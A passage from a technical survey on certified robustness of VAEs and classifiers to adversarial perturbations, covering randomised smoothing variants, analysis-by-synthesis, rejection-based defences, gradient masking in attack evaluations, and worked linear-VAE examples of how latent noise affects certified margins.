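Adding the noise deeper in the network saves time, but past a certain depth the constrained layers reduce accuracy too much. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, certification time fell from 88 to 48 seconds and the average radius fell from 1.17 to 1.06. None of the time saved on CIFAR10 came from compression, because the code in the main experiment had at least ten times as many numbers as the image. The system is a classifier with no decoder or KL penalty, so the results don't show how well a VAE's compressed code would tolerate this much noise.

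Without an encoder, the radius can't be converted from code space to pixel space. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, add noise to the codes of two image generators, StyleGAN and BigGAN, and certify the label that a classifier gives to the generated picture. This is a sensible way to compare classifiers, which was their purpose, but it offers no protection against edits to the picture's pixels.

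### Noise that is unequal or changes with the input

Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires the same σ in every coordinate and at every input. The encoder of a standard VAE violates both conditions.

Unequal noise is easy to handle by measuring the shift in each coordinate in standard deviations of its noise, as Camuto and colleagues do. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, prove that this works for many noise distributions. For Gaussian noise and two classes, the certificate covers every shift v with

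√((v₁/σ₁)² + (v₂/σ₂)² + …) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p₁)

This region is an ellipsoid. With standard deviations of 0.1 and 1 and p₁ = 0.99, it extends 0.23 in the first coordinate and 2.33 in the second. The largest ball inside it has radius min σ·Φ⁻¹(p₁), which is the numerator of Camuto and colleagues' formula. Using the whole ellipsoid instead of this ball gives the tighter version of the formula described earlier.

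Hong and colleagues choose a noise level for each pixel so that the noise does less damage to the pixels that matter most. Two of their three methods use a neural network to choose these levels. At large radii, they report a relative improvement of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy over earlier smoothing methods. They tested image classifiers with noise added to the input.

A σ that varies with the input is a more serious problem, as it was for Camuto and colleagues' margin. If the perturbation changes σ, we can infer little about the vote at the perturbed input from samples drawn at the clean one.

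*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets the noise level σ vary between inputs but requires it to be constant around each one. If σ is constant within a radius R_σ of an input, the classifier behaves there exactly like one with a fixed σ, and the usual theorem gives a radius R_c. The certificate holds up to the smaller of the two radii.

To obtain R_σ, they use a second smoothed classifier whose "classes" are a short list of allowed noise levels. This classifier's own noise level is fixed, so it has an ordinary certificate. Either certificate can fail through sampling error, so their failure probabilities add up. On CIFAR10, certified accuracy was 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% higher in relative terms than with earlier input-dependent methods at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. On ImageNet, the relative gains were 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The extra step adds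 about 60% to the computation at prediction time.

This repair does not apply directly to a VAE, because its encoder's σ(x) is continuous and changes at least slightly with almost any perturbation. One could round σ to a coarse grid and prove that the rounded value stays the same. With Barrett and colleagues' Lipschitz constant c for σ, a value in the middle of a rounding interval of width w stays in that interval for perturbations smaller than w/(2c). For w = 0.1 and c = 5, this radius is only 0.01, and it is smaller still for values near the edge of an interval. Fixing σ for all inputs, as Barrett and colleagues did in their experiments, is simpler and does not limit the radius in this way.

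### Outputs that are not labels

Reconstructions are lists of pixel values, so they can't be aggregated by majority vote. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) instead returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. To move this centre far, an attacker must move about half of the outputs.

The certificate uses a radius R chosen so that the ball of radius R around the clean centre still contains more than half of the noisy outputs after any allowed perturbation. The smallest ball containing at least half of the perturbed input's noisy outputs therefore has a radius of at most R. The probabilities of the two balls add up to more than 100%, so the balls overlap and their centres are at most 2R apart.

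Finding the smallest ball exactly can take a lot of computation, so Kumar and Goldstein centre the ball on the sampled output with the lowest median distance to the others, which raises the limit from 2R to 3R. R is roughly the distance from the centre that covers 87% of the noisy outputs at the clean input if the perturbation budget equals σ, or 98.5% if the budget is 2σ. With 10,000 samples for the centre and a million for R, the result holds with 99% confidence.

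The method works with any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and with a larger multiple of R it also works with some that obey it only approximately. For a face detector with perturbations of up to 0.5, the typical certificate guaranteed at least 80% overlap between the boxes drawn around the clean and the perturbed face. Kumar and Goldstein also certified the reconstructions of ordinary autoencoders on MNIST and CIFAR10, adding the noise to the pixels. For BigGAN they added the noise to the code and certified shifts in the code of only 0.01 to 0.05.

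These experiments did not include a VAE, but the proof would cover one. Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows the network to be random, so one could add noise to the image, let the VAE add its latent noise as usual, and take the centre of the reconstructions. The latent noise would contribute nothing to the proof, and it would make R larger if it scattered the reconstructions.

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the code instead of the output. They add noise to the image and average the encoder's outputs, each scaled to length 1. Their measure of change is cosine similarity, which is 1 for codes that point in the same direction and 0 for codes at right angles. Let S be ½(1 + the average similarity between noisy and clean codes). For perturbations of size up to ρ, the similarity between the averaged code of the attacked image and the clean code is at least

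2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ρ/σ) − 1

as long as Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ρ/σ. With an average similarity of 0.8, σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.25, the guaranteed similarity is 0.57.

The experiments used large deterministic encoders that place images and text in a shared space. For CLIP, one of these encoders, the average radius within which the similarity provably stays above 0.5 was 0.10 with σ = 0.5. It rose to 0.46 after Xia and colleagues added a network that removes noise before the encoder and another that corrects the code afterwards. The bound is conservative. At a perturbation budget of 0.5, it guaranteed similarity above 0.5 for 37% of images, but the similarity stayed above 0.5 for all the images they attacked.

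A similar bound for a VAE's encoder would not be enough to protect its reconstructions, because a decoder can turn codes with a cosine similarity of 1, such as (1, 0) and (3, 0), into very different images.

The remaining option is to average the outputs themselves. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, do this for networks that predict a single number, such as the angle of a rotated MNIST digit. If C is the variance of the prediction under the added noise, the average prediction moves by at most r for perturbations up to

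R = σ·√ln(1 + r²/C)

They derive this by working out the worst possible network, but there is a shorter route. Moving the noise by a distance d changes the average prediction by the covariance between the prediction and the ratio of the new noise density to the old one. The variance of that ratio is e^(d²/σ²) − 1, and a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

change ≤ √C · √(e^(d²/σ²) − 1)

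Setting the right-hand side equal to r and solving for d gives the formula. The same argument applies to a whole image if C is the largest variance in any direction of pixel space.

If G is the length of the gradient of the average prediction, Zhang and Frank obtain a tighter limit:

change ≤ d·G + √(C − σ²G²) · √(e^(d²/σ²) − 1 − d²/σ²)

In the toy VAE, σ is 0.1 and the decoder doubles the code, so C is 0.04 and G is 2. For a tolerance of 0.5, the variance alone gives a radius of 0.14. With the gradient, the second term vanishes and the radius is 0.25, which is exact. The encoder mean equals the pixel, so no division is needed. For a single random reconstruction, the margin was about 0.25 at π = 0.5 and 0.12 at π = 0.9, whereas the averaged reconstruction always stays within the tolerance up to 0.25. For a real network, C and G would be estimates, so the radius would hold only with high confidence.

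## Variational encoders placed in front of a classifier

A VAE can also protect a classifier, in which case the reconstruction may change as long as the label stays the same. The two best-known defences of this kind, both from 2018, take the label from the VAE itself. Another option is to pass the reconstruction to an ordinary classifier, so that a guarantee for the reconstruction can be turned into one for the label.

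### One VAE per class

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained ten VAEs, one for each digit. To classify an image, they search each VAE's code space for the code that best explains it, and choose the digit with the best explanation. They call this analysis by synthesis (ABS). Up to a constant, the score for class c is

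max over z of [ −‖g_c(z) − x‖² / (2s²) − ½‖z‖² ]

where g_c is the decoder for class c and s is the standard deviation of the assumed pixel noise. The encoders are needed only for training, because an attacker could fool them. At test time, the search tries 8,000 random codes per class and then takes 50 gradient steps from the best one. There is no latent noise in the prediction.

The score depends on distances between images, so it can only change gradually. Let e be the distance from x to its reconstruction by the correct VAE, and let d be the distance from x to the closest image that any other class's decoder can produce. A perturbation of size ρ increases the first distance to at most e + ρ and reduces the second to at least d − ρ. If only distances counted, no perturbation smaller than (d − e)/2 could change the label. With e = 3 and d = 5, for example, the margin would be 1. Including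 the penalty on the code gives

margin ≥ (d² − e² − s²‖z‖²) / (2(d + e))

where z is the best code for the correct class. (The paper's final formula has d in place of d² and a wrong sign, but the inequalities leading up to it give this version.) The argument holds however steep the decoders are.

The lower bound assumes that the searches succeed. A search that misses the closest image overestimates d, and therefore the margin. The classifier also has to find a code for the attacked image that is at least as good as the one for the clean image. Schott and colleagues acknowledge the first assumption and argue that the search is reliable because the code space is smooth and has few dimensions. Repeating the search with different random seeds gave an uncertainty of only 0.005 in the average margin. This is reassuring, but the repeated searches could all miss the same minimum. The margin is therefore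 a careful estimate of a lower bound rather than a certificate.

The estimate averaged an ℓ2 distance of 0.69 over the MNIST test set, and 0.60 for Binary ABS, a version that first rounds every pixel to black or white. For comparison, Schott and colleagues cite an average guarantee of 0.48 that Hein and Andriushchenko obtained for a classifier in 2017.

Schott and colleagues also attacked the models in many ways and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. Because the search makes it hard to compute gradients through ABS, they estimated gradients numerically and used attacks that need only the predicted label. They designed an attack on ABS that moves the image 1% at a time towards its reconstruction by the most likely wrong class. The table gives the median size of the smallest successful perturbation, followed by the accuracy at a fixed budget. The ℓ0 norm is the number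 of changed pixels.

| Model | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 (budget 1.5) | ℓ∞ (budget 0.3) | ℓ0 (budget 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
| Ordinary network, rounded pixels | 98.5% | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% | 11 / 38% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |

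ABS is clearly the most robust model in the ℓ2 norm. Many of its adversarial examples look like something between two digits, as expected if an attacker must move the image about halfway towards another class. ABS is much less robust in the ℓ∞ norm. Binary ABS does well in that norm, but much of its robustness comes from rounding the pixels, since an ordinary network with rounded pixels reaches 64%.

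The median successful ℓ2 perturbation against ABS is over three times the average lower bound, so most of the measured robustness is unproved. The method also scales badly, because it needs a separate VAE and search for every class. A preliminary version for CIFAR10 classified only 54% of clean images correctly.

### Rejecting suspicious inputs

*Resisting Adversarial Attacks Using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Losalka and Black, 2018) uses one VAE for all classes. It replaces the usual prior p(z) with a mixture of Gaussians, one for each class, and trains the encoder to place each image near the centre of its class's Gaussian. The encoder outputs only a mean, and the noise is the same for every input. The predicted label is the class whose centre is closest to that mean.

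The system rejects an input if its code is too far from that centre or if its reconstruction is too far from the input. This makes attacks harder, because to get a 7 classified as a 2, the attacker must move its code close to the centre for 2, and the decoder then outputs a 2, which doesn't look like the input.

On clean test images, the two checks gave these results:

| Data | Accuracy without rejection | Accepted and correct | Accepted and wrong | Rejected |
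|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.67% | 97.97% | 0.22% | 1.81% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.06% | 92.80% | 4.58% | 2.62% |
| COIL-100 (photographs of 100 objects) | 99.89% | 98.40% | 0% | 1.60% |

Ghosh and colleagues classify rejected inputs by searching for the code whose decoded image is closest to the input, then assigning the label of the centre nearest that code. This recovered 110 of the 181 rejected MNIST images. On images altered by a one-step gradient attack, the method's accuracy was 97% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 and 87% at 0.3.

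When that attack targeted only the encoder, at most 3.89% of MNIST images were accepted with a wrong label. In a stronger test, the attacker also had access to the decoder and both thresholds. Ghosh and colleagues took 1,000 images each from MNIST and SVHN and tried to turn every image into each of the nine other classes. None of the resulting images was accepted with a wrong label.

The SVHN result is surprisingly good. The system accepts 4.58% of clean SVHN images with a wrong label, so an attack that changed nothing should have succeeded on about 46 of 1,000 randomly chosen images. Perhaps the attack was tested only on images that the system classified correctly, but the paper doesn't mention this. Otherwise, the attack succeeded less often than leaving the images unchanged would have.

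Ghosh and colleagues did not prove a bound, but an argument like the one for ABS would give one. Let D be the distance from the clean image to the closest image that the decoder can produce from codes near a wrong centre, and let τ be the reconstruction threshold. An accepted input with that centre's label must lie within τ of such an image, so the perturbation must be at least D − τ. A Lipschitz constant for the decoder, or IBP, would give a lower bound on D. The certificate would not rule out smaller perturbations that cause the input to be rejected.

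### From a stable reconstruction to a stable label

Barrett and colleagues mention both defences as a reason to want robust VAEs. Their guarantee covers a VAE's random reconstruction, but neither defence gets its label from one. The guarantee is more relevant to a system that passes a VAE's reconstruction to a separate classifier.

Suppose this classifier gives the same label to every image within r of the mean reconstruction g(μ(x)). If the VAE is also (r, π)-robust around that point, a random reconstruction of the attacked image gets the same label with probability above π.

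If π is greater than ½, taking a majority vote over n independent reconstructions makes the label more reliable. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value, the vote is wrong with probability at most

exp(−2n(π − ½)²)

For π = 0.7 and n = 101, this is about 3 in 10,000. The exact binomial probability is lower, about 1 in 77,000. π comes from a proof, whereas randomised smoothing estimates its winning probability from samples.

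Barrett and colleagues' guarantee cannot be used directly in this argument, because it compares two random reconstructions, one clean and one attacked, and both can be far from the mean reconstruction. Suppose a one-pixel decoder outputs 0 for the mean code but almost always about 0.45 for noisy codes, and an attack raises the 0.45 to 0.9. With r = 0.5, the clean and attacked reconstructions are nearly always within r of each other. If the classifier's label changes just above 0.5, the label is constant within r of the mean reconstruction, but the attack still nearly always changes it.

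The simplest repair is to redo the proof with the clean code fixed at μ(x). Only the attacked code then contributes noise, and for a fixed σ the Markov bound becomes

margin ≥ √((1 − π)(r/a)² − ‖σ‖²) / b

where a and b are the Lipschitz constants of the decoder and the encoder mean. This is slightly better than the published bound, which subtracts 4‖σ‖². With r = 8, a = b = 5, ‖σ‖ = 0.1 and π = 0.7, the margin is 0.17.

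A tolerance of 8 is far too large for a classifier, however. Hein and Andriushchenko obtained an average guarantee of 0.48. If the label is constant only within that radius, even the noise-free margin r/(ab) is 0.019, so adding the VAE divides the classifier's certified radius by 25.

A smaller product ab would help, but two images a distance D apart have mean reconstructions at most abD apart, so a VAE with ab much below 1 can't reproduce the differences between its inputs. A proof based only on these constants therefore cannot show that a faithful VAE enlarges the certified radius by much, unless the classifier has a larger radius at the reconstruction than at the original image.

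CIVET bounds the reconstruction's distance from a fixed point, the original image, so its guarantee can be used here. But its average certified error of 0.0089 on MNIST, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 2.6. Even for ABS, the median successful perturbation is only 2.3, so this approach would probably certify the labels of few images. It would be better to propagate CIVET's box of codes through the decoder and classifier together and check the label at the end. The same proof would apply, without treating every image within 2.6 of the original as a possible reconstruction.

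### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

Without a certificate, the evidence for a defence consists of failed attacks, and sampling can make an attack fail simply by making the gradient noisy. Suppose the average slope of the loss in some direction is 0.1, but the slope for a single draw of the noise has a standard deviation of 1 around that average. One draw then gives the correct sign only 54% of the time, but the average of 1,000 draws gives it 99.9% of the time, so an attacker can find the correct sign by doing more computation.

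Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, analyse this effect for classifiers that average their scores over several draws. If the scores are linear in the input, an attack δ computed from one set of draws fails on another set exactly when

‖δ‖ < m / (G·cos α)

for every wrong class. Here m is the lead of the correct class over the wrong one, G is the length of that lead's gradient, and α is the angle between the attack and the direction that reduces the lead fastest. All three are calculated with the draws used for the prediction. If α is 90° or more, the attack fails at any length.

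More draws during the attack make α smaller. In experiments with Bayesian networks, dropout and noisy inputs, accuracy under attack fell as Däubener and Fischer increased the number of attack draws from 1 to 100 or more. They argue that more attack draws can never remove all the benefit of randomness, because the prediction uses fresh draws.

Their other results suggest that this remaining benefit is small. The number of draws used for prediction made little difference. A Bayesian network on Fashion-MNIST had 35.8% accuracy under attack when it predicted with one draw and 36.5% with 100. With many draws the prediction is almost deterministic, so most of the robustness that survives a well-averaged attack must come from the average classifier.

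Gradients can also mislead an attacker when there is no sampling. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) re-examined a family of classifiers closely related to VAEs. Like a VAE, an information-bottleneck model maps an image to a random code and penalises the amount of information in the code, but it predicts a label from the code instead of reconstructing the image. Earlier papers had reported that such models could be more robust than adversarially trained ones.

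On MNIST, the models did suspiciously well against a one-step gradient attack. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image a uniform grey, which should reduce accuracy to about 10%. The measured accuracy was higher, so the gradients were not leading to the strongest attacks. Korshunova and colleagues then ran a 40-step attack with a budget of 0.2 from many random starting points, and accuracy fell to zero with enough restarts.

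On CIFAR10, a standard 20-step attack made some undefended deterministic networks appear more robust than an adversarially trained network with a reported accuracy of 45.8% under attack. A stronger combination of attacks reduced the undefended networks' accuracy to zero. The best information-bottleneck model kept 15.8% accuracy, but the results varied widely between training runs. That model's loss was nearly flat around a test image, which explains why gradient attacks made little progress. Korshunova and colleagues consider it unresolved whether the bottleneck helps at all.

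Some newer tests show how the standard tools can fail for a random or unusual front end:

- *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) examines defences that use a diffusion model to clean an image before classification. AutoAttack, a widely used collection of attacks, counted a perturbation as successful after a single wrong output, which could be luck. Evaluating each candidate 20 times and keeping the one with the lowest accuracy made the attack stronger. The results then matched those of a gradient attack that averages over random draws.
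- *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) puts a fully differentiable network in front of a classifier. The combination resisted gradient attacks surprisingly well, which the paper attributes to masked gradients. Attacks that need no gradients can break such a model, but choosing at random between several of them defeats those attacks too. AutoAttack's version for random defences contains only gradient attacks, so it can miss the problem.

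Tests on VAEs themselves suggest the same. On a defended β-VAE, the attack by Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues was much more effective than the best older attack, but it was barely better on the same model without the defence. The defence had evidently weakened the older attack's search for perturbations as well as reducing the damage.

### Ellipsoids in code space

If a classifier reads the label directly from the code, there is no need to control the decoder. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) certify a classifier of this kind in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*. Their encoder is deterministic and is not part of a VAE, but its codes form roughly one Gaussian per class, the same structure that Ghosh and colleagues built into theirs.

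For each class i, they estimate the mean μᵢ and covariance Σᵢ of the codes and the share πᵢ of the data in that class. A code z gets the score

−(z − μᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (z − μᵢ) − log det Σᵢ + 2 log πᵢ

and the class with the highest score wins. The first term measures the distance from the class mean relative to the spread of the class in each direction, so the codes with equal values form an ellipsoid. Statisticians know this rule as quadratic discriminant analysis.

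The scores are quadratic, so it is easy to bound how fast the winner's lead can shrink. Let m be the lead over the runner-up, and let 2c be the largest rate at which the lead over any other class can initially fall. The curvature may speed up the fall. If λ is the largest amount by which it can do so (zero if it never does), a shift of length t leaves a lead of at least m − 2ct − λt². The label therefore cannot change for shifts of length below

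R_code = m / (c + √(c² + λm))

For two equally likely classes in one dimension, with means 0 and 4 and variance 1 each, a code at 0.5 has m = 12, c = 4 and λ = 0, which gives a radius of 1.5. This radius is exact because the decision boundary lies at 2, a distance of 1.5 from the code.

As with smoothing in code space, the radius for the image is R_code / L, where L is the encoder's Lipschitz constant near that image. The printed theorem multiplies only the square root by L, which gives too large a radius when L is above 1, but the proof applies L to the whole denominator. In Ghosh and colleagues' MNIST model, the class centres are √2 apart. If the Gaussians were equal and spherical, a code at its class centre would have a radius of 0.71, and an encoder with Lipschitz constant 5 would reduce this to 0.14 for the image. The guarantee would be deterministic, since the label depends only on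 the mean code.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues started from FARE-4, a version of the image encoder CLIP trained to resist attacks, and added layers trained to map each class to a round, Gaussian-like cluster of codes. The encoder's Lipschitz constant L was not known, so they estimated it around each image with CLEVER, a method based on sampled gradients. An estimate can be too low, which makes the radius too large, so the word "certified" is too strong for their results.

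On CIFAR10, they compare their method with earlier versions of randomised smoothing at several ℓ2 radii:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with adversarial training | 86.2% | 81.0% | 54.4% | 34.8% |
| Best ensemble of smoothed classifiers at radius 1.0 | 72.6% | 67.0% | 60.2% | 39.5% |
| Emmanouilidis and colleagues | 90.1% | 84.5% | 78.2% | 40.5% |

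On ImageNet, their figures are 45.7% at radius 1 and 31.1% at radius 2. The best method in their comparison, which cleans images with a diffusion model, reaches 67.0% and 42.2% but takes 36 minutes per image, compared with 2.7 minutes for theirs. Smoothing has an advantage in these comparisons because its radii hold with a stated confidence and do not depend on an estimated slope.

A second theorem covers codes that are only approximately Gaussian. If the KL divergence between the true code distribution and the fitted mixture is at most κ, certified accuracy on the real data is at most √(κ/2) lower than on the mixture. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 percentage points therefore requires κ to be at most 0.02, which is very demanding for codes with 128 coordinates. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report that every class passed a statistical test for Gaussian shape, but passing such a test does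 not bound κ.

The certified radius follows from the quadratic scores and L, so it holds for any data, even when the codes are not Gaussian, and certified accuracy can be measured directly on test images. The method mainly lacks a proven upper bound on L. The orthogonal layers in Barrett and colleagues' VAEs would provide one, probably with some loss of accuracy.

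## How the sampled latent noise enters each guarantee

Latent noise affects each guarantee differently. In Camuto and colleagues' formula, σ is in the numerator, so more noise seems to enlarge the margin. Barrett and colleagues' formulas subtract a noise term, and in CIVET, Xu and colleagues' method, the box of codes widens as σ grows. Randomised smoothing needs noise to give any guarantee.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because changing σ also changes other quantities in the formulas. A model small enough to solve exactly shows this.

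### A linear VAE solved exactly

Take a VAE with one pixel and one code coordinate. The encoder mean moves by the same amount as the pixel (b = 1), the decoder multiplies the code by a, and the tolerance r equals a, so r/a = 1. If the VAE decodes the mean code, the reconstruction stays within the tolerance for every perturbation up to 1. With a fixed σ, a perturbation of size δ leaves it within r of the clean mean reconstruction with probability

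Φ((1 − δ)/σ) − Φ(−(1 + δ)/σ)

The exact margin is the δ at which this probability falls to π. The table compares it with Camuto and colleagues' first-order formula, adapted to the stricter π in the lower rows, and with Barrett and colleagues' Markov bound. (Their χ² bound needs at least two code coordinates.)

| π | σ | Exact margin | First-order formula | Markov bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
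| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.85 | none |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.48 | none |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.02 | none |
| 0.95 | 1 | none | none | none |

The exact margin never exceeds the noise-free value of 1. At π = 0.5 the noise makes almost no difference, because a perturbation of 1 puts the mean code on the edge of the acceptable range, where the sampled code lands outside about as often as inside. At π = 0.95 the noise reduces the margin, which at σ = 0.5 is only a tenth of the noise-free value.

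Noise helps against perturbations larger than 1, but only if the required probability of an acceptable reconstruction, π, is below ½. At a perturbation of 1.2, decoding the mean always fails, while decoding a noisy code with σ = 0.5 gives an acceptable reconstruction 34% of the time.

As in the earlier toy VAE, the value of the first-order formula falls as σ rises, because Φ⁻¹(p) shrinks. Camuto and colleagues expect this shrinkage to be small when σ is small, but in the linear model it outweighs the growth in σ at every noise level. More generally, for a fixed continuous decoder with equal noise in every coordinate, σ·Φ⁻¹(p) approaches the distance from μ(x) to the nearest unacceptable code as σ goes to zero. The same distance limits mean decoding.

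The Markov bound is low partly because the inequality is loose and partly because the bound covers a harder criterion, which compares two independent noisy reconstructions. The exact margins for that criterion at π = 0.5 are 1.00, 1.00 and 0.44, so the bound still misses a large margin at σ = 0.5. By contrast, CIVET's box reproduces the exact margin in this model, which has a single coordinate and a linear decoder.

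### Noise as a way to learn about the decoder

The first-order column assumes that we know p exactly. At σ = 0.1, the probability of an unacceptable code is about 10⁻²³, far too small to measure by sampling. With 100,000 samples and the confidence bound that Cohen and colleagues use, the largest value the formula can certify is about 3.8σ. This changes the effect of the noise:

| σ | Formula with p known | Formula with 100,000 samples |
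|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.96 | about 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

With little noise, the samples never reach the codes an attacker would use, so they give no information about those codes. A moderate amount of noise therefore gives the best certificate, although it does not make the VAE more robust.

More noise also increases the margin that smoothing can certify for an unknown decoder. In the linear model, the average of many reconstructions moves exactly as the mean reconstruction does, so the output is equally stable at every σ, with a true margin of 1. A proof that uses only the variance of the reconstructions, like Zhang and Frank's, certifies a margin of 0.21 at σ = 0.1, 0.63 at σ = 0.5 and 0.83 at σ = 1.

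### A decoder that benefits from noise

Sampled latent noise can protect a VAE with a nonlinear decoder. Suppose the encoder again has slope 1 and a fixed σ, and the decoder gives an acceptable reconstruction for every code except those between 0.5 and 0.6 above μ(x). If the VAE decodes the mean code, a perturbation of 0.5 is enough to reach that range.

With σ = 0.1, the code lands in the band at most 38% of the time, wherever the attacker centres the noise. The guarantee at π = 0.5 therefore holds for perturbations of any size, but at π = 0.95 the margin is 0.34, smaller than without noise. With σ = 1, the code lands in the band at most 4% of the time, so the guarantee at π = 0.95 also holds for perturbations of any size.

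Camuto and colleagues' formula captures some of this gain. At σ = 1 and π = 0.5 it gives a margin of 1.82, compared with 0.5 for mean decoding. Barrett and colleagues' proof cannot capture the gain, because it counts every movement of the code as a possible movement of the reconstruction. Barrett and colleagues' margin is also small when the decoder's output jumps inside a narrow band, because such a decoder has a large Lipschitz constant.

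CIVET's box fails here too. At σ = 1 and 95% coverage, it extends 1.96 to either side of the mean even without an attack. The box therefore contains the band of latent values that decode badly, and the bound on the decoder's error includes those bad reconstructions.

The underlying theorem also allows support sets of other shapes, such as every code outside the band. The set of all acceptable codes would always give the exact answer. Xu and colleagues restrict the search to boxes because finding the best of all support sets can take a lot of computation. In CIVET, noise therefore loosens the guarantee because of the shape of the support set.

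### What training with noise does to the networks

So far both networks have been fixed. During training, the noise also changes what they learn. Kumar and Poole show this by expanding the VAE objective for small noise. With Gaussian pixel noise of variance 1, the average reconstruction loss is approximately

½·‖x − g(μ(x))‖² + ½·Σⱼ σⱼ²·‖Jⱼ‖²

where Jⱼ lists how fast each output pixel changes with code coordinate j. The first term is the loss for the mean code. The second penalises a steep decoder, especially in noisy coordinates.

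*Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Willetts et al., 2020) shows that adding noise inside other networks during training penalises functions with high-frequency components, meaning outputs that vary quickly as the input changes, and finds that classifiers trained this way have large margins. The bad band in the previous example is such a rapid variation, so training with noise should tend to remove it, and it would then be gone even if the VAE stopped using noise afterwards.

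For a linear VAE, we can calculate what training does to both networks. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, derive the best encoder and decoder in closed form. Reduced to one pixel with mean 0 and variance 1, and with pixel noise of standard deviation s below 1, their solution is

- code noise σ = s
- encoder slope and decoder slope both √(1 − σ²)

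The slope from input to mean reconstruction is 1 − σ². A VAE with σ = 0.5 therefore passes on 75% of any change to the input.

The same objective can be solved with σ held at some other value. The overall slope is then 1 − σs. Starting from s = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, we can double σ either after training or before it. With r = 1, this gives:

| VAE | Overall slope | Noise in the reconstruction | Margin at π = 0.5 | Margin at π = 0.95 |
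|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and used with σ = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 1.33 | 0.37 |
| Same networks, σ raised to 1 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.30 | none |
| Retrained with σ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.20 |

Adding noise to already trained networks makes both margins worse. Retraining with the extra noise makes the margin at π = 0.5 half again as large as the original VAE's, because the decoder slope falls from 0.87 to 0.50 while the encoder slope rises only from 0.87 to 1. At π = 0.95, the retrained VAE still does worse than the original because its reconstructions are noisier.

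Some of the gain comes with a loss of accuracy. For a pixel value of 1, the mean reconstruction is 0.75 in the original VAE and 0.50 in the retrained one. The margin doesn't reflect this loss because it is measured from the clean reconstruction. CIVET's image experiments measure distance from the original image. Measured that way, with mean decoding, the margin for a pixel value of 1 is exactly 1 in both VAEs. Retraining raises the margin for a value of 0.5 from 1.17 to 1.50 and lowers the margin for a value of 1.5 from 0.83 to 0.50.

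Real VAEs show a similar trade-off. In *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, the disentangling penalties that made attacks harder also lowered reconstruction quality. Applying the penalties to hierarchical VAEs, which have several layers of codes, recovered much of that quality, so the loss in the linear model does not carry over equally to every architecture.

### Two experiments that seem to disagree

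Camuto and colleagues found larger margins in VAEs trained with more noise. This is compatible with Barrett and colleagues' finding that ‖σ‖ mattered much less than the Lipschitz constants.

Camuto and colleagues let each VAE adapt to its noise level during training and used π = 0.5. The linear model also predicts a gain under these conditions. Their result does not show that the margin would grow at π = 0.95.

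Barrett and colleagues also trained with each noise level, but their largest ‖σ‖ was only 0.25. In Camuto and colleagues' strongest setting, σ was at least 1 in each of 20 coordinates, so ‖σ‖ was at least about 4.5, roughly 18 times as large.

A rough calculation suggests that noise with ‖σ‖ = 0.25 should have little effect. If the encoder and decoder are linear, with Lipschitz constants equal to the limit M, and r = 8, the noise lowers the margin at π = 0.5 by about 2% when M = 5 and about 15% when M = 12. By comparison, raising M from 5 to 12 divides the noise-free margin r/(ab) by almost six. The noise also has less to improve because the Lipschitz constraint already limits how steep the networks can become.

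Barrett and colleagues' finding is therefore good evidence about small amounts of noise in constrained VAEs, but it does not show what large amounts do in ordinary ones.

### Decoding without the noise

If much of the benefit comes from training, one could train with noise and then decode the mean code instead of a sample. The retrained linear VAE would then have a margin of 2.00 with certainty, compared with 0.20 at 95% probability if it kept sampling.

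Barrett and colleagues' guarantee still holds after this change, because their proof depends only on the value of σ at the time of use. The noise-free certificate is a special case of their theorem. When σ = 0 and π = 0, the Markov formula gives r/(ab). The output is then deterministic, so any property that holds with probability above zero holds with certainty.

CIVET bounds the decoder's error over a box that always contains every mean code the attacker can cause, so the bound also holds deterministically for the mean reconstruction. A new bound computed for mean decoding alone could be much tighter. In Xu and colleagues' one-coordinate example, with μ between 0 and 1 and σ up to 2, the 95% box is 8.1 wide, while the interval of possible means is 1 wide.

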